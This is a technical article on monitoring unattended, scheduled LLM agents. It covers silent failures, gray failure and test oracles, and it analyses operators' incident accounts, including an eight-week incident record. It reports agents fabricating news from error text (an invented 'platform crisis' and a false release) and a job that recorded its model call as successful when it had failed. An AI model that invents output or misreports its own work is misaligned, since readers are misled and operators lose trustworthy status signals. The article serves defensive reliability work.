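# Monitoring scheduled LLM agents that publish to people: silent errors, user-facing signals and read-only observers

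## How scheduled agents work and what their monitors see

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text in response to text. Developers turn an LLM into an *agent* by adding tools, such as functions that search the web, read files or run code, and a loop that returns each tool's result to the model until it writes a final answer. Most people use agents in a chat window, where they ask for something and wait. A *scheduled agent* instead starts when a timer fires, works without supervision, and sends its output straight to people as a news digest, an article, a post or a message. Whatever a run delivers is called its *artifact*.

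Operators monitor scheduled agents much as they do any other unattended program, with logs, status codes and alerts. An *observer* is any program or person that inspects an agent's runs or output to detect faults. The worst faults often raise no alert. The job finishes and the checks pass, but subscribers receive nothing, or receive something false that reads well. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) defines a *silent failure* as one whose error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. A failure is therefore still silent if it appears only in a log that nobody reads, or if the alert is too vague to use. The *silence span* is the time from the start of the failure until a person learns of it.

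### From the timer to the reader

In an invented example, an agent compiles a digest of town-council news for 300 residents every day at 09:00. A timer starts the agent, tools collect pages from the council's website and the local paper, the model writes six short items, a script publishes them on a web page, a bot posts the text to a Telegram channel, and a resident reads it. Nearly every step leaves a signal that a monitor can detect.

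Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from the AI company Nous Research, has a scheduler that could run this job. Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* includes an example that sends a summary of AI news by Telegram at nine o'clock. (Cron is the standard timer program on Unix systems, and people also use the name for timed jobs in general.) Once a minute, a background process called the gateway checks each job's next run time and starts a fresh agent session for every job that is due. The gateway records each attempt in a database before it contacts any model.

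An entry for 09:00 proves that the scheduler started the job. A missing entry is harder to use, because a stopped gateway cannot record that it has stopped. Hermes labels a job overdue once it is more than 15 minutes past its run time, and a health-check command returns an error code while any problem remains, but a person or another program has to check the label or run the command. Nous Research's *Script-Only Cron Jobs* recommends the operating system's own timer for watchdogs that must work while the gateway is down. The *missed-run alert*, which fires when an expected sign of success does not arrive in time, is based on the same reasoning.

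Next the agent fetches its sources. Each web server returns a three-digit HTTP status, and 200 means the server handled the request. Even then, the page may contain a cookie notice, a login form, last week's text or an empty list of results.

A *trace* is a fuller record, containing the sequence of model calls, tool calls and results in one run. In August 2026, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) published advice from engineers who run agents in production. They collect traces, cost figures and an append-only audit log. If a trace shows an empty search result followed by six confident news items, it contains enough evidence to reveal the problem, but someone has to compare the two. With hundreds of sessions a day, these engineers use software to screen traces for duration, cost, loops and tool errors, and people review only the runs it flags. A run with an empty search result and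 an ordinary cost would probably not be flagged.

Providers charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word, so a monitor can track what each run costs. The engineers advise an alert whenever a session costs some multiple of that agent's recent average. A spike usually means a loop or a context that keeps growing. A normal cost shows only that the run used a normal amount of text. Six items the model made up cost about as much as six drawn from real pages, possibly less. CNCF lists seven signals to watch, including repeated identical tool calls, the model's error rate and the growth of the audit log. None of them measures whether the text is true, although the same engineers warn that agents produce plausible output that is subtly wrong.

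Hermes also gives each run a status. It marks a run as failed only if there is a runtime failure, such as an exception, a timeout or an unreachable model, or if the first line of the model's answer is just `[CRON_FAILURE]`. Otherwise the run counts as a success, even if the agent finished its turn without doing the work. A success status therefore shows only that no exception reached the scheduler and that the model, whose work is in doubt, did not declare a failure.

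The publishing script returns an exit code, a number that every program passes to the operating system when it ends. Zero conventionally means success, but strictly it means only that the program ended without reporting an error. A script that copies an empty file to the web page also returns zero. Hermes can run a plain script without a model. It posts whatever the script prints, posts nothing if the script prints nothing, and sends an alert if the exit code is not zero. One sample script from Nous Research warns the owner when a disk is at least 90% full. It discards the disk-usage command's error messages and passes the rest of the output to a filter, which prints a line for each disk that is at least that full. If the disk-usage command failed, the filter would receive nothing, print nothing and return zero, so the owner would get no message, just as when the disks have plenty of space.

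Hermes tracks delivery separately from execution, so if the agent writes a digest and Telegram refuses it, Hermes records a delivery failure. A delivery is fully verified when the code that talks to the platform reports success and returns either a message identifier or the platform's raw response. For Slack, Matrix and Mattermost, that code returns neither an identifier nor a raw response, so Hermes accepts the deliveries but labels them unverified. Even a fully verified delivery shows only that the platform accepted the message. The operator may have specified the wrong channel, or the user's phone may not have made a sound. Nous Research notes that when Telegram delivers a digest without a push notification, users report that it never arrived.

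Monitors get hardly any signal when someone reads a post. A view counter shows that a phone displayed it. A resident may know whether the council voted on the library last night, as the post says, but no status, code or receipt records that.

### The marker that suppresses delivery

Many scheduled jobs should send a message only when something has happened. For these jobs, Hermes provides the marker `[SILENT]`. If the agent's final response contains it, the scheduler saves the response in a local folder and sends nothing. Nous Research gives the example of a job that checks a web server and should report only problems. Failed runs send a notice even if the marker is present, but this safeguard is limited because few problems count as failed runs.

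Suppose the search tool's password expires. The tool returns an empty list, and the model responds with the marker, as if there were no council news. No exception reaches the scheduler, so Hermes records a success and posts nothing. Residents see no post, just as they would on a day without news or if the gateway had died overnight. Nous Research's *Cron Troubleshooting* lists three likely causes when a job runs but delivers nothing: a problem with the delivery target, no output, or the marker. Subscribers can't tell these apart, but an operator can by checking the job list and saved files. Nous Research also warns against asking the agent to put the marker inside a longer explanation, because its presence suppresses the entire response, so a stray marker at the end of a digest would block every news item in it.

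Wu describes an accident with a similar mechanism in a system built on OpenClaw, another open-source agent framework. After finishing a task, the agent saved a completion note in a file it named HEARTBEAT.md. The runtime reserves that filename, and whenever the file has contents, it instructs the model to reply with only an acknowledgement token if nothing needs attention. The gateway strips this token from outgoing messages. For 13 hours the model answered every message from the user with the token, so the user received no replies, although each component worked as its designers intended. The fix was to stop the agent's file tools from writing to reserved files. A digest subscriber would have less evidence of such a failure than this user did, because a subscriber sends no messages that would go unanswered.

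The council digest would be more useful if it posted "no council news today" instead of staying silent. Readers could then tell a quiet day from a day when the gateway was down. They still couldn't tell whether the search had broken, because the model would write the same line in that case.

### Gray failure and differential observability

Well before LLMs, engineers dealt with systems that reported a healthy status while users were having problems. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) studied incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and concluded that most involved components that were malfunctioning but had not stopped. Standard designs for fault tolerance assume that a component either works properly or stops.

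The gray failure model has a system, an observer inside the system that checks its health, and an "app" that uses the system, which may be a program or a person. If neither the app nor the observer detects a problem, there is no failure. If both detect one, as after a crash, the system is soon repaired. If only the observer detects a problem, either it can act before users are affected or it has raised a false alarm. In a *gray failure*, at least one app detects a problem but the observer does not. The underlying condition, in which users experience a failure that the monitors do not detect, is called *differential observability*.

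In one of the Azure cases, virtual machines lost their network connection, for instance through a driver bug. The program that detects dead machines kept receiving their heartbeats, regular messages that mean "still running", because these travelled locally through the host computer instead of over the broken network. The problem went unaddressed until a user reported it.

Here, the system is the scheduler with its agent, the app is the resident who reads the digest, and the observer is whatever reads the run status. The model predicts trouble wherever the observer checks the system by a different route from the one the resident uses. Huang and colleagues also describe faults that start too small to matter, grow into a degradation that users notice but the observer misses, and end in an outage that everyone sees. The digest might shrink from six items to four when one website changes its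 layout, and then to two, and any alarm would come only when no items were left.

Huang and colleagues' definition leaves out the case that matters most for generated text. If the digest reports a vote that never took place and the residents believe it, both the observer and the users find the system healthy, so the definition doesn't count this as a failure. Wu uses the term *fail-plausible* for silent failures in which the system turns an internal error into fluent, false output. The definition of silent failure applies whether or not users notice a problem, because it depends on whether a usable error signal reached a person.

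Huang and colleagues propose measurements that approximate what users observe. A small program could subscribe to the Telegram channel and check that a post arrives by 09:15 and that its links open. Huang and colleagues do not think a cloud system can feasibly measure everything its apps observe, so some difference will remain. They also caution that heavy probing can burden a system already in trouble. That is one reason to prefer a *read-only observer*, which cannot change the agent's files, context, schedule or output.

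### The end-to-end argument

Checks at every step do not add up to a guarantee, as Saltzer, Reed and Clark explained in 1984 in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. Their main example is a file transfer. A program reads a file from computer A's disk, a network carries it in packets, and a program on computer B writes it to B's disk. The disk may return bad data, the software may copy something wrongly, the processor or memory may make an error, the network may lose or alter packets, and either machine may crash. A perfectly reliable network removes only one of these five threats. To be sure the file arrived intact, the transfer program must still read the finished copy back from B's disk, compute a checksum (a short number that depends on the file's contents) and compare it with the original's checksum. With this check in place, a more reliable network only reduces the number of retries.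 Their general claim is that some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the application at the two ends.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at M.I.T. that computed a checksum on every hop between gateways, so programmers assumed it was reliable. But the checksums didn't protect data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied from one buffer to another. Source files of an operating system passed through it repeatedly, and the owners of the damaged files ended up comparing them by hand with old listings.

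The council digest has the same structure. The HTTP status, exit code and delivery receipt each cover one step, but none covers the step in which the model turns pages into sentences. The argument therefore implies that errors will survive there and that somebody will eventually find them by reading. It also implies that the delivery receipt is of limited use. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, acknowledged every message it delivered, but this was of little help to applications, which needed to know whether the receiving machine had acted on the message.

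Low-level checks are still useful. Saltzer and colleagues point out that if a network drops one message in a hundred, long files will hardly ever arrive whole without some repair along the way. Retrying a failed download will likewise prevent many bad digests, but it cannot show that a digest is good. That is harder to check than a file transfer because there is no original to compare the digest with.

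### The oracle problem

Software testers have a name for the missing original. A *test oracle* is a procedure that tells a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of 2015, define what an oracle would have to do. Let *a* be a record of what someone fed to a program and how the program responded, let *D* be the oracle at hand, and let *G* be the ground truth, an ideal oracle that is always right. Then:

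- *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), meaning that whatever it accepts really is correct;
- *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*), meaning that it accepts everything correct.

An exit code is a nearly complete oracle for the digest, since a correct digest rarely comes with an error code, but it is far from sound, since a success code does not reliably mean the digest is correct. Barr and colleagues call this kind of check an implicit oracle, one that detects "obvious" faults such as a crash. Of the 694 publications they collected, 317 concern oracles based on a formal specification of what the program should do, and only 56 address cases where no automated oracle is available.

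Nobody can write a formal specification of a true and sensible account of last night's council meeting. Lecture slides from COINSE, a software-engineering research group, list two kinds of program that testers cannot practically test, those that compute an answer nobody has yet and those that produce too much output to verify. The digest partly fits both descriptions, because an operator who already had the news would not need the agent, and checking every item against its sources takes about as long as writing it. Partial oracles are still possible. Metamorphic testing, one of the methods in the survey, checks known relations between outputs rather than the outputs themselves. For example, the reported result of a vote should not change if the agent receives the same pages in a different order. A digest that fails this check is faulty, but the agent can also pass by making the same error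 each time.

When automated checks cannot judge an output, the remaining oracle is a person, who has expectations and local knowledge that no specification contains. DevelopSense, a site on software testing, quotes the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker as saying that testers can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. A cosine of 4.2 must be wrong, for example, because cosines lie between −1 and 1. Similarly, a resident who gets Monday's items again on Thursday can tell that the digest is wrong without having attended the meeting. In *user-view observation*, a person deliberately uses this ability by reading the delivered output as its user would, to find faults. It is likely to work well on digests that are missing, stale or absurd, but much less well on a plausible report of a vote that never happened.

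### Why a schedule differs from a chat

Saltzer and colleagues observed that small gaps do little harm in a live voice call over a network, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat what was lost. The listener to a recorded message can't, so the recording needs to be more accurate. Chat is like the call, since a person who has just asked a question notices when no answer comes and can query an odd one. The output of a scheduled agent, such as the council digest, is more like the recording. Its readers also didn't ask for this morning's edition, so they may not notice if it doesn't arrive.

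The agent also cannot ask clarifying questions during scheduled runs, because Hermes disables the tool for doing so. By default, a delivered digest does not enter the chat's history. If a resident replies that an item is wrong, the agent has no record of the item beyond any text the reply quotes.

In a scheduled job, an expired password or a badly worded prompt spoils every edition until somebody changes it, whereas a mistake in chat usually spoils one answer. Each Hermes run starts in a fresh session, by default without memory of earlier runs, so nothing in the agent's context shows that yesterday's digest was empty too. After three failed runs in a row, Hermes adds a suggestion to fix, pause or remove the job to its failure message, but a run that produces an empty digest with a good status isn't counted as failed. Switching the model used for chat also switches the model that writes the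 digest, starting with the next run, unless the owner has set a model for the job or for all scheduled jobs.

Hermes can give a job another job's latest output as context. A continuity setting also gives a job its own previous output, with an instruction not to repeat what it already reported. Nous Research offers this setting so that a news job does not send the same stories twice. However, a false item in Monday's digest then becomes part of Tuesday's context, and the instruction could keep the true version out because the digest has already covered the story. Error documents can also be passed as context to the next run so that it can recover, but the model may treat the error text as source material.

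### What each kind of evidence can establish

Silent failures are hard to study because nobody reports the ones they don't notice. Accounts by people who ran the agents, typically blog posts or bug reports, show that a failure can happen and often how long it went unnoticed, but not how common it is, because people write up the failures they found and thought worth reporting. An incident record that one team keeps under fixed rules, such as Wu's, also gives the number of failures and how long they went unnoticed, but only for a single system. Such a record still omits failures that nobody has noticed yet, as Wu acknowledges.

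In a controlled experiment, researchers break a tool on purpose and read what the model then writes. This can establish the cause of a behavior and its rate for the models and prompts tested, but not how often tools break in service. Tests of detectors use runs with known faults and count misses and false alarms. The detector is often an *LLM judge*, a language model that assesses another model's output. Results carry over to daily use only as far as the known faults resemble the unknown ones, so some operators first run a detector in *shadow mode*, recording its verdicts without letting them trigger alerts or affect scores. In *sabotage validation*, someone deliberately breaks the system or the detector to confirm that a check depends on what it is meant to test.

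Researchers who pre-register a trial fix their hypotheses and analysis before they collect data, so they cannot pick the flattering result afterwards. Their findings hold for the setting of that trial and may differ for other agents and readers. User reports come from real use, but they only show what people noticed and bothered to mention, so a false digest that every reader believed would produce no complaints.

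## Operators' accounts of runs that deliver nothing

Three people who run scheduled agents have published blog posts about runs that delivered nothing while their monitoring showed no problem. The failures went unnoticed for 18 days, about four days and less than one day. These first-hand reports have not been independently verified, and because they are self-selected, they can't show how common such failures are. They contain enough technical detail to work out which checks would have caught each failure, and how soon.

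### Two scripts that stopped before they reached the agent

In *I Cron-Scheduled 7 AI Agents. 2 Silently Failed for 18 Days*, Imoto describes a setup with two content sites. Each site had an observer, a strategist and a marketer that ran daily at 09:00, and a seventh agent ran on Saturdays. A shell script started each agent, wrote a log and published an article if the agent decided to. Imoto also had traces, a dashboard and Telegram messages. The scripts themselves sent the messages when they succeeded or hit certain errors.

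Both marketer scripts depended on a Python file in another repository. Imoto renamed that file while tidying up, and from then on each script stopped with an import error within its first ten lines. The Telegram code came later in the script, so it never ran, and the cron entry discarded all output, including the error message. Imoto writes that the two agents were never spawned, but cron did start their scripts every morning. The scripts failed before they called the model, so they produced no traces. The dashboard showed a steady five runs a day and did not indicate that Imoto expected seven.

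Imoto noticed on day 18 and doesn't say what made him look. That day he put every script in a wrapper that records its exit code and reports it to an outside monitoring service, even if the script fails. Within ten minutes both marketers appeared on the service's dashboard with a configuration error, and the next morning they published again.

Some details in Imoto's account don't fit together. Six daily agents and one Saturday agent don't add up to the seven runs a day he reports. He says an import error makes Python exit with code 1, but the dashboard showed 64, the code he had reserved for configuration errors, before he had opened the agents' code. He also says silent cron jobs were number seven on the list in his earlier post, *I Tested My AI Pipeline 6 Times and Found 9 Bugs*, but number seven there is a missing check for wit, and none of the nine bugs matches this failure. The main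 story is still plausible, because an import error combined with discarded output would cause this silence, but I wouldn't rely on the finer details.

Imoto also claims that cron's email setting alone would have caught the fault the same morning. That is wrong for the setup he describes, because his entries discarded their output. According to the Linux manual page *cron(8)*, cron mails whatever output a job produces, so he would have had to stop discarding it first.

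### A scan in which every item scored zero

*When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero* (2026) is about Loud Camel, a tool that helps academics promote their research. It runs a daily scan for each user, uses an LLM to score the items it finds, and delivers the relevant ones. One Sunday the scan scored a couple of dozen items, found none relevant and delivered nothing, which looked like a week without good matches.

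The model had reached its output limit and stopped in the middle of a string. Its answer was in JSON, a text format that nests named values inside one another, and was invalid because it broke off partway. The parser, which turns the text into data, had a repair routine for such cases. The routine collected any name-value pairs it could find, whatever their level, and put them in one flat list.

In an invented example, the model's output breaks off at `{"paper1": {"score": 8}, "paper2": {"score": 3, "reason": "cites`. The repair routine might return only `{"score": 3}`, which passes type checks because it is valid data of the expected type. The next piece of code looks for `paper1` and `paper2`, finds neither, and gives both papers the default score of zero.

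Two days later the same fault appeared at another point where the program called a model, and a third followed the day after. The post describes a four-day outage, which fits those dates, but its last line mentions a user waiting for a week. It doesn't explain how the developer found out.

Some model providers report truncation. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that every successful response includes a field giving the reason the model stopped, where `max_tokens` means it hit the limit. Since a truncated answer counts as a successful response, a program that only handles errors will miss it. The post doesn't name Loud Camel's provider, so this field may not have been available. Checking it also wouldn't catch every empty result, because Claude, Anthropic's model, sometimes returns no content with normal completion as the reason.

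The developer proposes two fixes. The parser should return only the complete outer parts of a truncated answer, or nothing. The scoring code should then check that the identifiers it sent have come back before it assigns any zeros, and log a warning if they haven't.

### A publisher with nothing to publish

*The Silent-Success Trap* is Hughes's account of running a one-person company with more than 40 scheduled agents. Each agent records "ok" or "fail" in a ledger, and a health agent reads the ledger every day and pages him about problems. One morning the blog publisher ran at 09:30, found no approved drafts, noted this in its report and exited with a success code. Drafts had got stuck in quality review, so no post went live.

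Two of Hughes's alarms did check output, but neither fired. One fires when no post has appeared for 14 days, and a post had gone out the day before. The other fires after three empty days in a row, and this was the first. He found the gap the same day with a command that checks whether a post went live today. It looks for a database row and a file with today's date, then compares both with the publisher's report. Hughes doesn't say whether the command ran routinely or whether he already suspected a problem, so the short silence span may be partly luck. He also writes that the publisher reported success, although the report he quotes records that there were no drafts. His post ends with a link to his own monitoring product.

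A similar account on the site of Kalungi, a marketing agency, describes a job that prepares the writer's day. The job started at 05:48 and the scheduler recorded a success, but the job wrote no files and added nothing to its database. The writer noticed nine and a half hours later, when they opened the app and found the day missing. They now open the output file each morning, which takes four seconds.

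### Missed-run alerts

A missed-run alert catches failures like Imoto's. Each time the job finishes, it sends a short web request, or ping, to a monitor on another machine, which alerts the operator if a ping is late. Imoto used Healthchecks, whose software other organisations also run under their own names. One of these installations, UGA PD Healthchecks, describes the method as a dead man's switch. The guide at another, healthchecks, lists failures the monitor can detect from outside the affected machine, including a power cut and a cron program that isn't running.

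Imoto's wrapper pings after every run and includes the exit code. He uses code 78 when a marketer decides that nothing is worth publishing, and he exempted that code from his Telegram alerts because he would learn to ignore alerts after false alarms. But according to UGA PD Healthchecks' *Signaling failures*, the service treats every nonzero code as a failure, so it would raise the false alarms he was trying to avoid. The wrapper could send zero on those days and keep 78 for its own log.

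A missed-run alert would not have helped Loud Camel or Hughes, since both jobs finished and would have sent their pings on time. A stricter ping helps somewhat. Mychecks' *Configuring Checks*, from another installation of the same software, describes a filter that accepts a ping as a success only if it contains a chosen phrase, such as "Backup successful", and can treat anything else as a failure. Hughes could have made the publisher send such a phrase only after publishing a post. But the job still produces its own success message, so a job that wrongly records a post as published will pass.

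### How long each rule waits

An alarm's threshold matters as much as what it measures. Suppose a blog publishes daily at 09:00 through Sunday 31 May, and every run after that fails to publish. For the missed-run alert, assume the failed runs send no success ping.

| Rule | First alert | Time after the first miss |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-run alert with a two-hour grace period | Monday 1 June, 11:00 | 2 hours |
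| No post for 26 hours | Monday 1 June, 11:00 | 2 hours |
| Three empty days in a row | Wednesday 3 June | About 2 days |
| No post for 14 days | Sunday 14 June, 09:00 | 13 days |

A *freshness check* measures the age of the newest artifact. If its limit is *F* and the job's normal interval is *P*, it alerts *F* − *P* after the first miss. Under Hughes's rule, this delay is 14 − 1 = 13 days. With a limit of 26 hours, the check would alert as soon as the missed-run alert does, and it measures the post rather than the run.

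Loose rules can also miss a partial failure. A daily blog that published only once every 13 days would never trigger the 14-day rule, and one that published every third day would never trigger the rule about three empty days.

Tighter limits cause more false alarms. *Simple and Effective Cron Job Monitoring*, from Healthchecks' own site, recommends a grace period a little longer than the job normally takes. If the blog job takes ten minutes, a two-hour grace period is generous, but the extra delay before an alert hardly matters to readers of a daily post.

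### Checking the artifact at its public address

An *artifact-existence check* fetches the delivered item from the place where readers get it. Hughes's command is similar, but it checks the database and the folder rather than the public site, and a post could be in both and still be missing from the site if the upload failed. A program on another machine should request the public page and look for today's edition, since yesterday's may still be at the same address.

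This check would have caught Hughes's missing post. It would also have caught Imoto's missing articles if it could distinguish a failure from a day when the marketer chose not to publish. Loud Camel's user received a scan, but it was empty. Catching that requires a *minimum-content check*, such as a rule that the artifact must contain at least one item.

How well such a rule works depends on how often an empty result is genuine. Suppose a scan has 24 items and each independently has a 10% chance of being relevant. Then 0.9²⁴, or about 8%, of correct scans will be empty, and a daily scan will raise a false alarm roughly every 12 days. If the chance is 20%, the share of correct scans that are empty falls to about 0.5%, or one false alarm roughly every 200 days. The scores are a better clue, because 24 items that all score exactly zero are more suspicious than 24 with low but different scores.

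A digest of invented news would still pass all of these checks.

### Counting items from source to reader

*Count reconciliation* means counting items at each stage of a pipeline and accounting for every difference. Engineers used it on large data systems before LLM agents existed. Uber's *Introducing Chaperone* describes a tool that counted every message at each stage of the company's data pipeline to detect loss, delay and duplication. The tool grouped messages into ten-minute windows by when the original event occurred, according to the *Chaperone* code page. Uber has since retired it, but the method needs little more than a few counters.

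Imoto found it useful to compare the number of agents due to run with the number that ran. The number due to run has to come from the schedule, because a dashboard built from traces can only count agents that ran.

Loud Camel's counts reveal the failure only if "scored" means that the model returned a score for the item. The counts are then 24 received, none scored and 24 given a default. If items given a default also count as scored, the counts are 24 received, 24 scored, 24 rejected and none delivered, and the totals agree. An error rate would also have missed the failure. Google Cloud's *Data processing services* suggests measuring a pipeline's correctness as the ratio of items with processing problems to all items, but Loud Camel's code recorded no problem with any item, so the ratio would have been zero.

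In Hughes's pipeline, counts of drafts written, approved and published would have shown where work was piling up. They would also have distinguished a stuck review from a day when nobody wrote anything. Imoto's code for a deliberate skip would not make that distinction, because a publisher with no approved drafts could return it in both cases. The age of the oldest waiting draft might have given an even earlier warning than the counts. *Care and Feeding of Data Processing Pipelines*, USENIX's summary of a talk by a Google engineer, recommends tracking the age of the oldest unprocessed data.

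If the council digest's search tool breaks and returns an empty list, every count is zero, just as on a quiet day, so counting doesn't detect the failure. One remedy is to have each run also search for a page that should always be there, such as the council's list of members. If that page is missing from the results, the search is probably broken.

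## Eight weeks of incident reports from one agent system

Imoto, Hughes and the developer of Loud Camel each chose one failure to write about. Wu, an independent researcher, kept a record of one system for eight weeks and included every silent failure that met fixed criteria. In a few of these incidents, the user received text from the system that looked complete but was false.

### The system and the rules for inclusion

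The system is a personal assistant built on OpenClaw. It has run on a single Mac since early March 2026 and exchanges messages with its user over WhatsApp and Discord. Several of its roughly 40 scheduled jobs use LLMs to write digests and analyses from a knowledge base of more than 1,100 notes. Wu designed and operates the system and is evidently also its user. Claude, working as a coding assistant, helped build the system, co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The agent runs on other models, mainly Qwen3-235B.

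By 11 June the system had 4,286 unit tests, which run small pieces of code on prepared inputs. It also had 827 governance checks, which test whether files, settings and schedules follow written rules.

The record includes incidents that occurred between 9 April and 2 June 2026 and reached the live system. Each also had a silent phase, when something was broken but every automated indicator looked healthy, and a completed postmortem (a written analysis of what went wrong). Twenty-two incidents qualified. Wu also counted, more loosely, the occasions when an error signal existed somewhere but reached nobody in usable form. There were at least 28, more than the number of incidents, because some incidents contained several.

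The postmortem protocol required the operators, before fixing anything, to draw the chain of causes from the first external event to what the user saw, and to reconstruct the timeline, to the minute where the logs allowed. They also had to explain why the failure happened then and not earlier, name a trigger, an amplifier and a concealer, and propose new rules or checks. Wu adopted the protocol after the second incident and applied it retrospectively to the first two. It was strict partly because the coding assistant would otherwise quickly match a symptom to a plausible fix. In one case the operators tried five fixes in a row for a problem that only required copying one file.

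### Five classes of failure

Wu first sorted the incidents by the job or file that had failed. Because the same mechanism kept turning up in unrelated jobs, Wu instead classified the incidents by how the error escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | How the error escapes notice |
|---|---|---|
| A. Environment quirks | 1 | The code is right, but the production machine behaves differently from the development machine |
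| B. Mistaken design assumptions | 4 | The code and its tests share an assumption that real inputs or file locations violate |
| C. Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | Some layer discards the error or strips out its cause |
| D. Fabrication | 4 | The system turns faulty context into confident false output |
| E. Omissions and blind diagnostics | 8 | Someone skips a deployment step, or a diagnostic tool fails and its empty result looks normal |

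Class A also includes six smaller events. In one, the Mac's version of awk, a text-processing tool, stopped at a badly encoded character, which caused a monitoring script to fail. The script was down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. Wu also discusses this episode under class E, so the classes overlap.

A class B program read the model's answers by position, treating every three lines as one item. When the model left out a line, every later field shifted by one place, and the user received messages with a separator string in the title. A test that used only complete three-line items would not have caught this error.

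In class C, an evening digest failed two days running, and the alert contained only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The digest failed because daytime jobs had used up a backup model provider's free quota. The provider's response included this reason, but three programs handled the response in turn and each dropped part of the explanation. Wu counts such incidents as silent even though the owner received an alert, because the alert gave no usable information, and accepts that other people might classify two or three of the 22 incidents differently.

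In a class E incident, the operators wrote, tested, registered and deployed a new daily analysis job but did not add it to the cron schedule. A helper script could report success even when the new schedule had failed to install, and because the job never ran, it wrote no log that could reveal the problem.

Wu created a new class, or split an old one, whenever two postmortems in a row did not fit. The last nine incidents all fitted the five existing classes, but this is weak evidence for the scheme because only the two operators who devised the classes classified the incidents.

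### From a bad character to a "platform crisis"

Class D is where Wu places *fail-plausible* failures, in which the system turns an internal error into fluent, false output. The clearest case began in a nightly job that looks for connections across about 290 notes. A first round of model calls extracts "signals" from the notes, a script stores them in a cache, and a last call writes an analysis. The failure went like this:

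1. Some text that the system had collected from the web contained a surrogate, a Unicode code that is valid only as half of a pair.
2. The job tried to package the text as JSON for the model. The function that writes JSON raised an error partway through and left a truncated request.
3. The adapter, the program that passes requests to model providers, answered with HTTP status 400, which means that the request was malformed.
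4. The job's logging function printed the error message to the same output stream that carried the signals.
5. The calling script saved everything on that stream, so the cache filled with lines such as `HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON`.
6. The last model call, with instructions to find themes across the signals, received the error lines and produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)
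7. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

No alert fired. Wu suggests that trouble at a platform was the most likely story for a model to build around error-code vocabulary. That is plausible, but one incident isn't enough to test it.

The repair that mattered most was three characters of shell script. Command-line programs have two output streams, standard output for results and standard error for diagnostics. The calling script used command substitution, a shell feature that runs a command and keeps whatever it writes to standard output. An invented sketch:

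```
log() { echo "$1"; }                   # error text joins the results
signals=$(extract_signals notes.txt)   # keeps everything on standard output
```

If `extract_signals` calls `log`, the error message ends up in `signals` with nothing to distinguish it from a finding. Changing the first line to `log() { echo "$1" >&2; }` sends the message to standard error, which command substitution doesn't capture, so the model never receives it.

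The operators also made the job remove surrogates and handle encoding errors, and they added warnings about polluted input to the prompt. Removing surrogates deals with only one cause. A timeout or an expired password would have put a different error message into the same cache, with the same risk that the model would build a story around it. Redirecting the stream keeps any error that this function logs out of the cache, but it does not recover the signals the job failed to extract. On its own, it would have left the model with a smaller or empty cache, and someone would still have had to read the error log to find out why.

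### A false success and a false release

When its model call failed, a weekly review job fell back on a simple filter that picked lines out of the source material. The filter picked leftover section headings, and the job delivered them as the review. The job wrote `"llm": true` into its status file whether or not the call had succeeded, so the failed call was recorded as a success. The result looked acceptable at a glance, and the failure lasted for weeks. Six separate faults in the same job each made the others harder to see.

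The false release came from an evening digest. The job had given the model a list of that day's research papers as background. From this the model inferred that the user's own project had shipped, and it announced a community release with an invented source label. The version number was real but existed only in the project's internal changelog. Wu attributes the error to missing labels, since the background material was true but did not show where it came from. The project's owner would know it had not shipped, but another subscriber to the same digest would have had little reason to doubt the announcement.

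In the fourth class D incident, the model invented repair instructions after a system alert had entered the chat history.

These incidents are less alike than their shared label suggests. Wu writes that in all four the model behaved as trained and the system had supplied it with polluted context. But no model wrote the headings in the weekly review, as Wu acknowledges elsewhere by calling that incident a hallucination implemented in shell. That incident is also hard to reconcile with the claim that class D is specific to LLM-based systems. The false release fits the definition of fail-plausible only if a missing label counts as an internal error. Only the platform crisis has a complete chain from a technical error to a false story, so there is good evidence that this can happen but almost none about how often.

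The operators responded to class D with source labels and with prompt instructions that forbid particular kinds of claim, including exact phrases from past fabrications. Wu reports that the targeted patterns, such as long causal chains and conclusions introduced by "therefore", fell by 53% to 92% in the affected job. These figures don't measure how much of the text was true, since a model could invent something without using any of the forbidden patterns.

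### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Each postmortem divides the cause into a *trigger* (the external event that starts the failure), an *amplifier* (the design flaw that spreads it) and a *concealer* (whatever keeps people from noticing it). In the platform crisis, the trigger was the surrogate and the amplifier was error text on the results stream. The concealer was arguably the lack of any check that the cached text consisted of real signals. In the weekly review, the concealer was the status file that always recorded a model call.

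Wu advises repairing the amplifier and the concealer as well as the trigger, because new triggers will keep arriving, while the other two are part of the design and finite in number. The stream redirection is a good example. However, each added defense can itself fail. An audit that changed the schedule it was meant to check caused three incidents.

Two days after the operators fixed a missing import in one file, an automated editing tool introduced the same mistake into eight scripts. The missing import crashed a new validation step in each script, and a guard that lets jobs continue after such errors skipped the step, while every test passed. The operators respond to such repeats by turning the lesson into a written rule and then into a scanner that searches the whole code base for violations. By the end of the study they had 23 rules and 14 scanners, and no mistake covered by a scanner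 had recurred. However, they built many of these defenses during the eight weeks, so some had little time to fail.

The protocol required the people writing the postmortems to name a trigger, an amplifier and a concealer, and they would have found all three in almost any incident. Wu's finding that nearly every postmortem had this three-part structure therefore isn't evidence of how silent failures are structured. The division is still useful as a checklist for repairs.

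### The 60-day backup failure and other silence spans

Wu reports failures that stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. The shortest was the accident with the reserved filename. In the longest, a backup to an external drive kept failing with the error `EPERM` ("operation not permitted").

The operators tested six explanations, including the drive's format, file ownership and a loose connection, and ruled out each one. They found the cause in the operating system's log. macOS blocks programs started by cron from accessing protected locations unless the owner grants the Full Disk Access permission. The same restriction had blocked the tools they were using to investigate. Blocked tools returned nothing, and the diagnosis script recorded that as a normal result. Nous Research's sample disk script has the same weakness because it discards error messages. The operators now save each tool's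 error output separately and label access denials explicitly.

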